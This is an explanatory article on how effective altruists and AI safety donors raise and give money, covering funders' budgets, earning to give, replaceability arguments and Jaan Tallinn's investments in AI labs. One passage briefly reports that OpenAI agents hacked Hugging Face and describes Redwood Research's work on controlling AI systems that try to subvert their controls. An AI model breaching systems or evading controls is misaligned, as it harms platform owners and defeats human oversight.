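# How effective altruists and AI safety researchers have earned, invested and donated money

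## Effective altruism, AI safety and where the money comes from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or per hour. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The two share many people and a lot of money. Since the late 2000s, people who worry about dangerous AI have tried to pay for safety work by taking high-paid jobs, investing in AI companies, trading on their forecasts of the technology and donating shares in the companies they work for. Some of this wealth grows with the AI industry, which is why people inside and outside the movement criticize these ways of funding safety work.

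Effective altruism's methods come from charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to compare charities by what they achieve per dollar, and its top recommendations still go to groups that supply malaria medicine, bed nets, vaccines and nutritional supplements. Effective altruists compare whole problems in much the same way, asking how important, how neglected and how tractable each one is (whether more work would help). According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), AI safety would probably not exist in its current form if the movement had not rated it highly on these measures. Transformer, a news site, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety.

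Effective altruism moved from bed nets to AI through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Greaves and Tarsney set out the standard argument in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Technologies such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI already put humanity's whole future at worrying risk, and society could reduce that risk a good deal, for instance by developing technical safety tools for AI. If the future may hold a vast number of lives, even a small cut in the chance of losing it is very valuable. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Ben Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled similar reasoning from about ten years ago, which combined a low probability with "a really big outcome". People can also support AI safety without accepting longtermism, because expecting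 dangerous systems within a few years is reason enough.

The two groups are also not identical. Coefficient also spends heavily on global health and farm animals. Berger told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside EA.

### Why donors pay for safety work

Safety research has few natural customers. Epoch AI, for example, is a nonprofit that publishes free data on how fast AI models improve, so no single reader has much reason to pay for the data. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives this lack of commercial incentive as a reason for supporting Epoch. Governments normally pay for public goods like this, and the United States and Britain do have AI safety institutes, but Berger thinks these institutes have struggled to keep staff and that governments move too slowly. Frontier labs, the companies that build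 the most capable models, also do safety research, but Berger says "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

Smith raised the case of Redwood Research with Berger. Redwood is a nonprofit laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control even when the systems try to subvert the controls. In July 2026 agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, and OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse the breach. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so because his organisation paid for it. Still, the claim is easy to believe of groups that investigate a company's accidents, because the company is the obvious paying customer but also the one they should least depend on.

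One exception is Theorem, a start-up that develops tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, which began as a research nonprofit. Companies also give. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a nonprofit funding platform, reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA has committed computing time that it values at $250 million, over five years, to safety and security research in Britain.

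### How the funding grew

In the 2000s there was hardly an AI safety field to fund. The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to start in 2000 and which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on individual donations, many of them small. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that its staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became the field's other main funder. Since 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grants for him, mostly for reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Its grants totalled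 $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The organisation said it was moving quickly because its leaders think that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because they want organisations to have time to grow before a possible wave of new donors arrives.

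The most useful single figure for the whole field comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies priorities for AI safety donors and has published the work in a series of posts called *SHUT UP AND MULTIPLY*. Stein-Perlman estimates that philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, with about $1.2 billion going through Coefficient and $400 million coming from everyone else. The estimate uses a slightly strict definition of which nonprofits qualify. It excludes frontier labs' spending on their own safety teams, government spending, political donations and investments in safety start-ups.

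Manifund offers a check, funder by funder. These are the largest entries:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Major donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own funds; it does not seek donations |
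| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Several donors |

With the smaller funders included, the 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, or $1.6 billion without the OpenAI Foundation. The close match with Stein-Perlman's total is partly luck, because Manifund's list counts some dollars twice when one funder passes money to another, and a few entries include work outside AI. The $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 exceeds Coefficient's own figure because Manifund adds a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The two sources also differ on Coefficient's share for 2026, probably in part because Muehlhauser's figure of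 around $1 billion covers only Good Ventures, while Coefficient also steers gifts from dozens of other donors.

Expected funding is also uncertain. Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, but as of November 1, 2026, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants that it had described in June as close to final. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the promise is no longer on its website, and Manifund's staff doubt that the fund ever gave the money.

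Whichever total is right, about three quarters of Stein-Perlman's comes through Coefficient Giving, and most of that comes from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Moskovitz's money also accounts for the recent growth of Tallinn's fund. Of the $63 million that the fund's main round recommended in 2026, Tallinn supplied $34 million, about what the fund gave in 2025, and Moskovitz supplied the other $29 million. Coefficient is trying to raise more from other donors. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger reported more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes, over twice the previous year's amount. Coefficient has also acknowledged a drawback of such concentration. It said that it had been slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was glad a smaller independent fund had moved first.

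By other measures, the field is still small. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy was about twenty times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. In the talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the head of Manifund estimated that spending on AI was between 100 and 1,000 times spending on safety.

### What a donated dollar changes

Donors who want to know what a gift achieved need to know its counterfactual impact as well as its size. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or the money. If someone gives a research group $100,000 that Coefficient would otherwise have given it, the group has the same budget either way, and the effect of the gift is whatever Coefficient does with the $100,000 it kept.

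The marginal value of money is the good that one more dollar does, given what donors already spend. It can be far lower than the value of the average dollar. An institute's first million dollars may pay for its founders and their best idea, while its twentieth pays for projects near the bottom of their list. Stein-Perlman guesses that a year of the whole nonprofit field is worth 50 billion marginal dollars, roughly thirty times what donors will pay for it in 2026. If so, a researcher who accounts for one five-thousandth of the field's value is worth $10 million a year in extra donations. The 50 billion is a personal guess, but a ratio well above one makes sense because funders tend to pick the best projects first and many good researchers work for far less than their work is worth.

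Money can even sit unspent while organisations need it. Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had too few grantmakers, and that each unfilled post usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. A reader who had evaluated grants for Tallinn's fund found this hard to reconcile with the fact that well-known safety groups could plainly use more money. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from anyone but Coefficient, to avoid depending on it, and that others could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's standard for grants. If so, the value of a donation depends on who gives it. Coefficient claims that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety.

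### Four ways of raising the money

Wages are the simplest source. Some people choose a job mainly for its pay so that they can donate a large part of it, which is called earning to give. They receive the money monthly, and the job may have nothing to do with AI.

A donor with capital can buy equity, a share of ownership, in a young AI company. Someone who owns 0.01 percent of a company worth $300 billion has $30 million on paper. The company can spend the donor's money on researchers and computers. The donor may gain some influence, and may wait years for a chance to sell.

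Someone who buys a chipmaker's shares on the public market, by contrast, normally buys them from another investor, so the chipmaker receives nothing directly, although a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later. Traders can sell at any time and can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones.

Finally, employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares. They earned their stake by working rather than investing, and their wealth is concentrated in one company, which decides when they may sell. Even after the company lists on the stock market, a lockup usually stops insiders from selling for some months. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have pledged such shares to charity.

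Much of this wealth passes through donor-advised funds (DAFs), charitable accounts that let donors give now and recommend grants later. Donors can't take back what they put in. An engineer who gives $1 million of shares to a DAF in 2026 can usually claim the tax deduction that year and wait until 2030 to recommend the first grant.

### Three questions

The same three questions apply however people raise the money: how much of it reached safety work, how earning it affected the development of AI, and how it affected the judgement of those who gave and received it.

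Money counts as delivered only once an organisation has received it as a grant. A pledge may lapse, shares may lose their value before anyone sells them, and a donor-advised fund (DAF) may hold a gift for years before any safety researcher receives the money. The counterfactual impact of a delivered grant still depends on what other funders would have done.

The effect on AI development depends mostly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the job or supplied the capital anyway. Stein-Perlman thinks betting on big AI companies has a negligible effect on the pace of progress. Readers of Stein-Perlman's post *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy* (2026) largely agreed about ordinary listed shares, but one suspected that a big specialised fund could speed up innovation in chips. An investor who disclaims any harm because others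 would have put up the money anyway cannot also take credit for keeping a careful company alive.

Judgement is the hardest of the three to measure, because people seldom notice their own bias. One of the same readers worried more about how AI stocks affect their owner than about how they affect the world, because the owner gains a "reason to root for an AI boom" and to play down the risk. Recipients face similar pressure if their donors get richer when the companies they are supposed to criticise do well. Manifund reports that since October 2026 Coefficient's stated default has been to keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies it invests in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in the companies that its policy grants might affect.

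## Taking a high-paid job in order to donate

Around 1750 John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached that his followers should gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. People who earn to give follow much the same advice, though they also try to work out which gifts do the most good. Their more direct source is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a 1972 paper by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer imagined a man who walks past a drowning toddler because a rescue would muddy his suit and make him late for work. Most people condemn the man, and Singer argued that they should equally condemn someone who could save a distant child at small cost but doesn't.

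Singer was writing about what people do with the money they have, and others then asked which job they should take. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer in Boston, collected early examples in *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). The philosopher Peter Unger wrote in 1996 that it was seriously wrong for many law professors to stay in their posts when they could join a corporate firm and give away most of the higher pay. Jack Norris, a co-founder of the animal charity Vegan Outreach, reminded activists in 2004 that money buys educational materials.

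Brian Tomasik came to the idea as a student in 2005 and published an early version of *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* in 2006. In high school he had belonged to a club that sold pizza to raise money against hunger. A sale took five to seven hours of the members' time and brought in about $150, while a friend's father probably earned $100 an hour. Tomasik often wondered why the club didn't just ask the father for an hour and a half of his pay.

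William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, and his former student Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to give career advice to people who want to do good. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life. Late that year, at the height of the Occupy protests against Wall Street, MacAskill gave a talk at Oxford called "Want an ethical career? Become a banker". The organisation called taking a high-paid job in order to donate "professional philanthropy" until Kaufman complained in 2012 that the term was confusing and Tomasik suggested "earning to give".

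### The donors and their sums

In May 2013 Dylan Matthews profiled several of these donors for The Washington Post under the headline *Join Wall Street. Save the world.* Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer scientist, wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm, lived with three roommates and gave to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation estimated at the time that $2,500 would save a life. At that rate, half of a $100,000 salary would save 20 people a year, and analysts at Trigg's fund could earn well over $100,000. Kaufman, then at Google, and his wife Julia Wise said they had lived on $10,000 in 2012. They gave away at least 45 percent of their income, and in 2010 they had allowed themselves $38 each a week for nonessentials.

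Kaufman's later career shows how the case for donating can change within one working life. He aimed to give half of his income from 2009 onwards, and mostly did so after the first year, when he forgot to budget for taxes. In 2017 he left Google for a company that was building a mobile payment system in Ethiopia, but lost the job within months. He then spent two months interviewing people on both sides of the argument about AI risk, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, but made little progress in understanding why they disagreed. He went back to Google and to donating, and was a little sad about it because the projects he most admired now had other funders. In 2022 he took a much lower salary at a nonprofit that looks for engineered viruses in wastewater, and he still gives away half of what he earns.

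None of the donors in Matthews's article talked about AI. Some of the small gifts that kept the early Singularity Institute going must have come from salaries, but the well-documented donors of this period gave mainly to global health. Kaufman's clearest link to AI safety is indirect. He gave to 80,000 Hours in 2012, when his money made a real difference to its budget, and the organisation later made AI its main concern. Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to take a trading job in order to donate, became rich by founding a cryptocurrency exchange rather than by saving his wages.

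### The replaceability argument

A donor might do more good than the person whose salary the donor pays. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) compares two careers open to a graduate called Sophie. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or she can earn $150,000 elsewhere, live on $50,000 and donate the rest.

MacAskill gave four reasons for Sophie to take the high-paid job. First, her $100,000 would pay for two charity workers. Second, she could give to the best charity she knew of, whereas few people can choose to work at the best one, and the best health programmes in poor countries achieve about 60 times as much per dollar as the median. Third, if she changed her mind about which problem mattered most, she could redirect her donations much more easily than retrain. Fourth, charity jobs are competitive, so if she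 turned hers down, someone nearly as good would do it. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, she would add only one life a week by taking the charity job. Someone would replace her in the high-paid job too, but would probably give little away, so nearly all of her donations would be money that charities would not otherwise receive.

MacAskill combined these reasons by multiplying them. He guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half of the benefit from her own charity job would have happened anyway. Her donations would therefore do 40 times as much good as her charity job (2 × 10 × 2). He called the figures conservative, but if the graduate can get a job at the better charity herself, the tenfold gap disappears and the factor falls to four.

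The same comparison can be made for AI safety. Suppose a programmer can donate $150,000 a year, and a safety researcher costs $100,000 a year. Her donation would fund 1.5 researchers. If she instead took a research job that would otherwise go to someone 80 percent as good, she would add only 0.2 of a researcher, so donating looks 7.5 times as effective.

If nobody else would have taken the post, she adds a whole researcher by taking it, and the advantage of donating shrinks to 1.5 to 1. It probably shrinks further, because an organisation that can't fill this post may not be able to fill the posts her donations would fund either. If *p* is the chance that any given post stays empty, taking the job adds 0.2 + 0.8*p* researchers, and donating adds 1.5 × (1 − *p*).

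| Chance that a post stays empty | Researchers added by taking the job | Researchers added by donating $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

The two options are equal when the chance is about 57 percent. The table slightly undervalues donations, since an organisation can save unspent money or buy computing time with it, but it also overvalues them by counting every new hire as equal to the programmer. If new hires are only as good as the runner-up, her donation is worth at most 1.2 researchers.

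The runner-up's next move matters as well. Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that one appointment sets off a chain of replacements. The runner-up may take a post at another safety group, whose own second choice then goes somewhere else, and so on until somebody leaves the field. Tomasik works through a simple version with a fixed number of posts and employers who agree on the ranking of candidates. In this version, a newcomer displaces only the weakest person who would have had a job. If that person is half as good as the programmer, the programmer adds 0.5 of a researcher rather than 0.2.

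Donations also set off chains of hiring. Tomasik imagines a charity that spends $40,000 to hire an analyst called Bob, who produces 1.3 units of good. Bob would otherwise have produced 1.0 at another charity, which now hires Chris, who produces 0.6 and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The donation raises the total from 1.0 to 1.9, a gain of 0.9 rather than the 1.3 that the donor sees. The cost can also be higher than the salary. If a charity pays $25,000 to someone who would otherwise have earned a high wage and donated $75,000, hiring that person costs the cause $100,000.

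MacAskill's argument also depends on the donor being hard to replace. That assumption was reasonable in 2013, when few people gave away a third or more of their income. It is less reasonable where a large foundation would fund the same group anyway.

### From scarce money to scarce people

By 2015 the advice had changed. In July of that year 80,000 Hours (2015) asked four of its staff what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give long term. They answered 10, 15, 15 and 20 percent. The straw poll was meant to correct the impression that the organisation mostly recommended banking, which 80,000 Hours admitted it had helped to create. It had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy when it launched, and it had not pushed back when journalists, drawn by the controversy, wanted to focus on the idea.

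The figures were low mainly because effective altruist organisations generally reported a greater shortage of talent than of money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Good Ventures planned to spend several billion dollars over 30 to 40 years, and people were needed to find good uses for it. Good ideas also seemed to attract funding. Research on the responsible development of AI had been extremely niche a couple of years earlier and now had millions of dollars from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. In January 2015 Musk announced a gift of $10 million, as much as 200 people in Trigg's position would give in a year at $50,000 each. Tomasik credits the gift partly to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so an author may sometimes raise more money than a trader can donate.

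The evidence of a talent shortage soon looked weaker. When 80,000 Hours informally surveyed organisations at EA Global, the movement's main conference, they said that on average they were only slightly shorter of people than of money. Only 10 percent of attendees planned to earn to give for the long term, below the 15 percent that 80,000 Hours staff had suggested. The effective altruist Peter Hurford replied to the poll in a post called *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people …* and proposed something closer to 50 percent, or even 80, without much confidence in the number. Hurford argued that effective altruist groups created so many opportunities to donate per staff member that they needed more donors.

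80,000 Hours had warned that the shortage of people might be temporary, since a field as small as AI safety could grow and absorb far more money. The field did grow, but its money came mostly from a few very large fortunes. Matching the $1.6 billion that Stein-Perlman expects donors to give in 2026 would take more than 10,000 people giving $150,000 each. Coefficient Giving, meanwhile, has money but not enough grantmakers to give it out. Someone who could do that job well, and whom Coefficient could not easily replace, would have to earn an extraordinary amount to do as much good by donating.

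In 2026 the menu of career reviews at 80,000 Hours lists earning to give under "Other top paths", beside journalism and founding new organisations. A separate list of AI-focused careers has eight entries, from technical safety research to advocacy. This placement partly reflects 80,000 Hours' bet on reducing AI risk, which it concedes may not work out. Donating still makes sense for people who are much better at earning than at research or policy, and for anyone willing to fund groups that want to depend less on Coefficient.

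### Harm done on the job

In a 2013 paper, MacAskill also defended taking jobs that many people consider wrong, if they pay sufficiently more than a harmless job. In his example, Sophie could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. He argued that if she refused, someone else would do the work, probably with less concern for the climate. Her taking the job would not raise the company's emissions, and the people she gave to would be better off, so even the victims of climate change would have no reason to want her to refuse.

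Financial trading is harder to justify, because a trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill answered that she doesn't intend the harm and, if she avoids the worst trades, does less of it than her replacement would. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm. MacAskill compared such careers to Oskar Schindler's. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately mismanaged them, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

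Two years later 80,000 Hours withdrew part of this defence. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd wrote that people were using the argument to ignore the harm in a job altogether. He argued that a worker's effect is smaller than it looks, but nobody knows how much smaller, and a very harmful job would still do a lot of harm if the effect were halved. An employer may also fail to find anyone else at the same salary. The same reasoning had put people off useful jobs, because they assumed that somebody equally good would take them, and Todd apologised for not correcting the error sooner. He kept the narrower point that someone who gives away 30 percent or more of their income is probably adding money that charities would not otherwise have had.

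Critics of finance also warned that donors may misjudge their own share of the blame. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a practical ethics institute, observed that donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do while sharing responsibility for the harm with a whole industry. The post quotes Allen, a critic who claims more than three decades on Wall Street, as saying that to undo the damage, everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to donate "more than they have ever made." Allen was judging an industry, and one programmer's contribution to a crash might be tiny, but a donor who counts every life her money saves ought to count her part in the losses just as carefully.

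### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, published the best-known argument against this kind of reasoning in 1973. In his example, George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and produce more. Someone who counts only consequences will tell George to accept. Williams thought George had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments, and that this reason remains even if a keener chemist would replace him.

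MacAskill accepts this verdict on George but thinks few graduates are in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against finance or oil, he says, and others are mistaken about what their commitments require. A climate campaigner hates oil companies because they damage the climate. If her salary from one would pay for more climate protection, he argues, integrity requires her to revise that feeling. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but did so for years to support Karl Marx.

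The reply works for someone who came to dislike an industry without much thought, but less well for someone who has considered the matter and believes the product is dangerous, as some AI safety donors believe the most advanced AI systems are. These donors can't treat their reluctance to help build such systems as a leftover prejudice. They may still decide that the donations are worth it, as Engels did, but then they are overriding Williams's reason rather than showing that it doesn't apply.

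### Character and institutions

In a June 2013 column that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted, *New York Times* columnist David Brooks worried that the job would change Trigg. He wrote that people slowly come to resemble their colleagues and their daily work: "You will become more hedge fund, less malaria." He also feared that Trigg would learn to love humanity in the abstract and care less about the people near him, and would turn himself into a machine for redistributing wealth.

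80,000 Hours shared the first worry, since psychologists have found that people's social groups strongly influence them, but it replied that Brooks had offered no evidence that the danger outweighed the benefits. It advised donors to choose decent firms, spend time with other altruists and announce their pledges publicly. It answered the objection about treating oneself as a means by pointing out that hundreds of people would die of malaria if Trigg stopped giving, and that their lives are ends in themselves too.

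The evidence on how earning to give affects character is thin. It comes mostly from people who were happy to talk about their giving, and those who drift into keeping their money are unlikely to write about it. At 27 Trigg was programming for a Chinese banking company and still donating half of his earnings, according to a passage by MacAskill that Philanthropy Daily quotes. Kaufman has continued to donate half of his through several changes of job. Tomasik spent four years at Microsoft's search engine, enjoyed it, and found that arguing about philosophy with colleagues made them better friends. Tomasik also cites Simon K, who gave up earning to give because he couldn't stay passionate about business, found it hard to socialise with colleagues who had other values, and wasn't sure that the charities he liked could use more money. His experience falls short of corruption, but it is the kind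 of drift that Brooks had in mind.

Amia Srinivasan, also a philosopher, made a political objection in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She argued that effective altruists treat the world as given and ask only what one more person or one more pound can do in it. A banker who buys bed nets leaves trade, debt and exploitation as they were, and may come to depend on the arrangements that made the bed nets necessary. Srinivasan also defended something close to Williams's view. She wrote that a person shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even for a net gain, because "it's your life, and it matters, morally speaking, what you do with it".

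Effective altruists reply that nothing stops a donor from paying for political change. Srinivasan grants this and mentions Engels as an example. MacAskill had ended his paper by saying that his argument held only because the world was so unequal, and that he hoped for a world in which it would fail. In AI safety, the objection has less force against the donations, because donors pay for work on regulation as well as technical research. It has more force against the salaries, because people who earn well from technology have a motive to prefer accounts of the problem in which technology companies and their employees are the solution. Srinivasan noticed in 2015 that concern about AI was popular in Silicon Valley, and asked who doesn't want to believe that their work is of "overwhelming humanitarian significance".

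### 80,000 Hours' rule on harmful careers

MacAskill moved towards the critics' position. By 2015 he no longer recommended the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm, such as selling products that no informed customer would buy. He then co-wrote 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), which advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even if the benefits seem greater. The article still uses Schindler as an example, but only as an exception for emergencies.

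The article's reasons for avoiding harmful jobs would matter even to someone who cares only about consequences. A harmful job can damage the reputation of the donor and of the whole movement. It can also weaken the donor's character and motivation. A person who calculates that the benefits are unusually large has probably overestimated them, especially if she gets the salary. Most philosophers surveyed don't accept consequentialism, so it would be rash to choose a career on the assumption that it is true. A similar, less harmful job is often almost as good. For example, someone who might have sold deceptive financial products could try venture capital.

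For cases that remain uncertain, 80,000 Hours suggests a test:

1. Compare the total benefits with the total harms, including the hidden ones. If the harms are larger, refuse the job.
2. If the benefits are confidently 100 times larger, they plausibly outweigh moral rules against doing harm. People with different moral views might set the figure anywhere from 10 to 1,000.
3. If the ratio is between 1 and 100, ask whether the job uses harm as a means, whether the people who lose out have consented, and whether it involves exploitation or injustice. A bad answer to any of these is usually a reason to refuse.

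When the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough. The article considers a person in finance who earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to GiveWell's recommended charities. If the benefits had to be 100 times the harm, a year of that work could do no more harm than a $500 donation to the same charities would offset. If five times were enough, the limit would be $10,000. Few people could estimate the effects of a trading job precisely enough to know whether the harm was below either limit.

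The test is even harder for work on AI, where the possible harm is a small contribution to a very large danger. Tomasik warns that the direct effects of military companies, and of software and hardware companies that speed up AI, may cancel much of the good that their workers' donations do. This warning covers some of the best-paid jobs now open to programmers who worry about AI, including jobs at AI labs that pay partly in shares.

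## Buying into AI companies to influence them: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy

A few of the wealthiest people who worry about AI have bought shares in AI labs, partly in the hope of influencing them, even though investing gives the labs capital. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, has done so since DeepMind was a start-up.

Tallinn found Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays while he was still at Skype, and wrote his own software to put them in order. They met in 2009, and Tallinn came away convinced that AI would be the most important subject in the world. He began to donate to researchers and to invest. He bought about 1 percent of DeepMind, a London laboratory, after Peter Thiel made the first large investment, and served on its board until Google bought the company in 2014. By April 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor's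 *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Semafor also reports that he offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but in the end gave it nothing. *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), however, lists him among OpenAI's early backers.

At an effective altruism conference in 2018, Tallinn said that he supported almost only nonprofits. He argued that an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other, and that companies which planned to do basic AI research and then profit from it almost never succeeded. Three years later he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, a company of this kind, which raised $124 million. He had got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei and several colleagues were leaving OpenAI to start it, partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety.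 Tallinn was glad to see a lab that put safety first, but he also told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might make all the labs move faster.

Tallinn has said he invests in AI companies to displace investors who don't care about safety, to have a voice inside the companies, and to spend the proceeds on safety work.

### Displacing other investors

Founders sell a limited number of shares in a funding round. If people who worry about AI buy them, a venture capital firm can't, and the company starts out with fewer owners who want growth above all. Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care".

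In 2025 he wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He thought that without him, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher price. In his view, the founders had turned to investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. If he is right, his 2021 investment displaced money from other investors.

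The effect didn't last long. Google had invested $300 million by the spring of 2023, and Amazon later put in $8 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised more than $80 billion, over 600 times as much as the round that Tallinn led. At the end of that week, two ordinary venture firms each held a stake worth about $25 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Safety-minded donors could never have displaced capital on that scale, and a venture firm that misses out on one AI lab can invest in its competitor.

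Tallinn's caution limits the effect further. In the spring of 2024 he told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts a podcast, that he tries above all not to accelerate the companies he invests in, and so is "always like a small investor". A small investment does little to speed a company up, but it also displaces little of other investors' money and buys few votes. Tallinn did, however, lead Anthropic's first round, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

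If Tallinn is right that the money was replaceable, he can fairly say that his capital did little to speed up Anthropic. But then he can claim at most that displacing other investors gave the company unusual owners for about its first two years. That could still have mattered, since founders make many lasting decisions early, but he hasn't pointed to a decision that would have gone differently under venture capitalists.

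### A voice inside the company

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would create a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, the grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, as someone who shared his worries. Muehlhauser's appointment to the board is the most concrete influence on Anthropic that anyone has credited to Tallinn, and it lasted until Muehlhauser left in 2024.

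In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked labs to pause their most advanced experiments for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs Tallinn had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed", Tallinn told Semafor the next month. He complained that people at the labs were worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic the most careful of the labs and said it had held back its chatbot, Claude, for safety reasons. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be working with such dangerous technology, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train new models.

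Tallinn later claimed even less influence. When Hsu asked in 2024 whether he went to Anthropic's headquarters and yelled at Amodei to stop, Tallinn said that he didn't try, because it wouldn't work. They spoke again in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic had delayed the release of a powerful model called Mythos. Tallinn saw the delay as the first serious sign that a lab might restrain itself. Hsu asked whether he had helped bring it about, and he answered "not directly". He explained that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew, and that from Estonia it was hard even to follow what was happening. He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

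Tallinn had more visible success at Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. His investment company held just under 9 percent of it. Kahn reports that Tallinn also gave Faculty 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in 2018 and 50 bitcoins in 2020 to pay for safety research. Together they were worth about $750,000 when he gave them. Faculty's chief executive said the money had helped to hire several specialists. Faculty may have listened to Tallinn more because he was a shareholder, but he got the safety work by paying for it separately.

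### Spending the proceeds on safety

In 2025 Tallinn summed up his policy on LessWrong as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He wrote that he gives more when he is richer, and that his donations are needed more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well. An investor with no influence over AI companies could use the same defence, provided that the money arrives in time.

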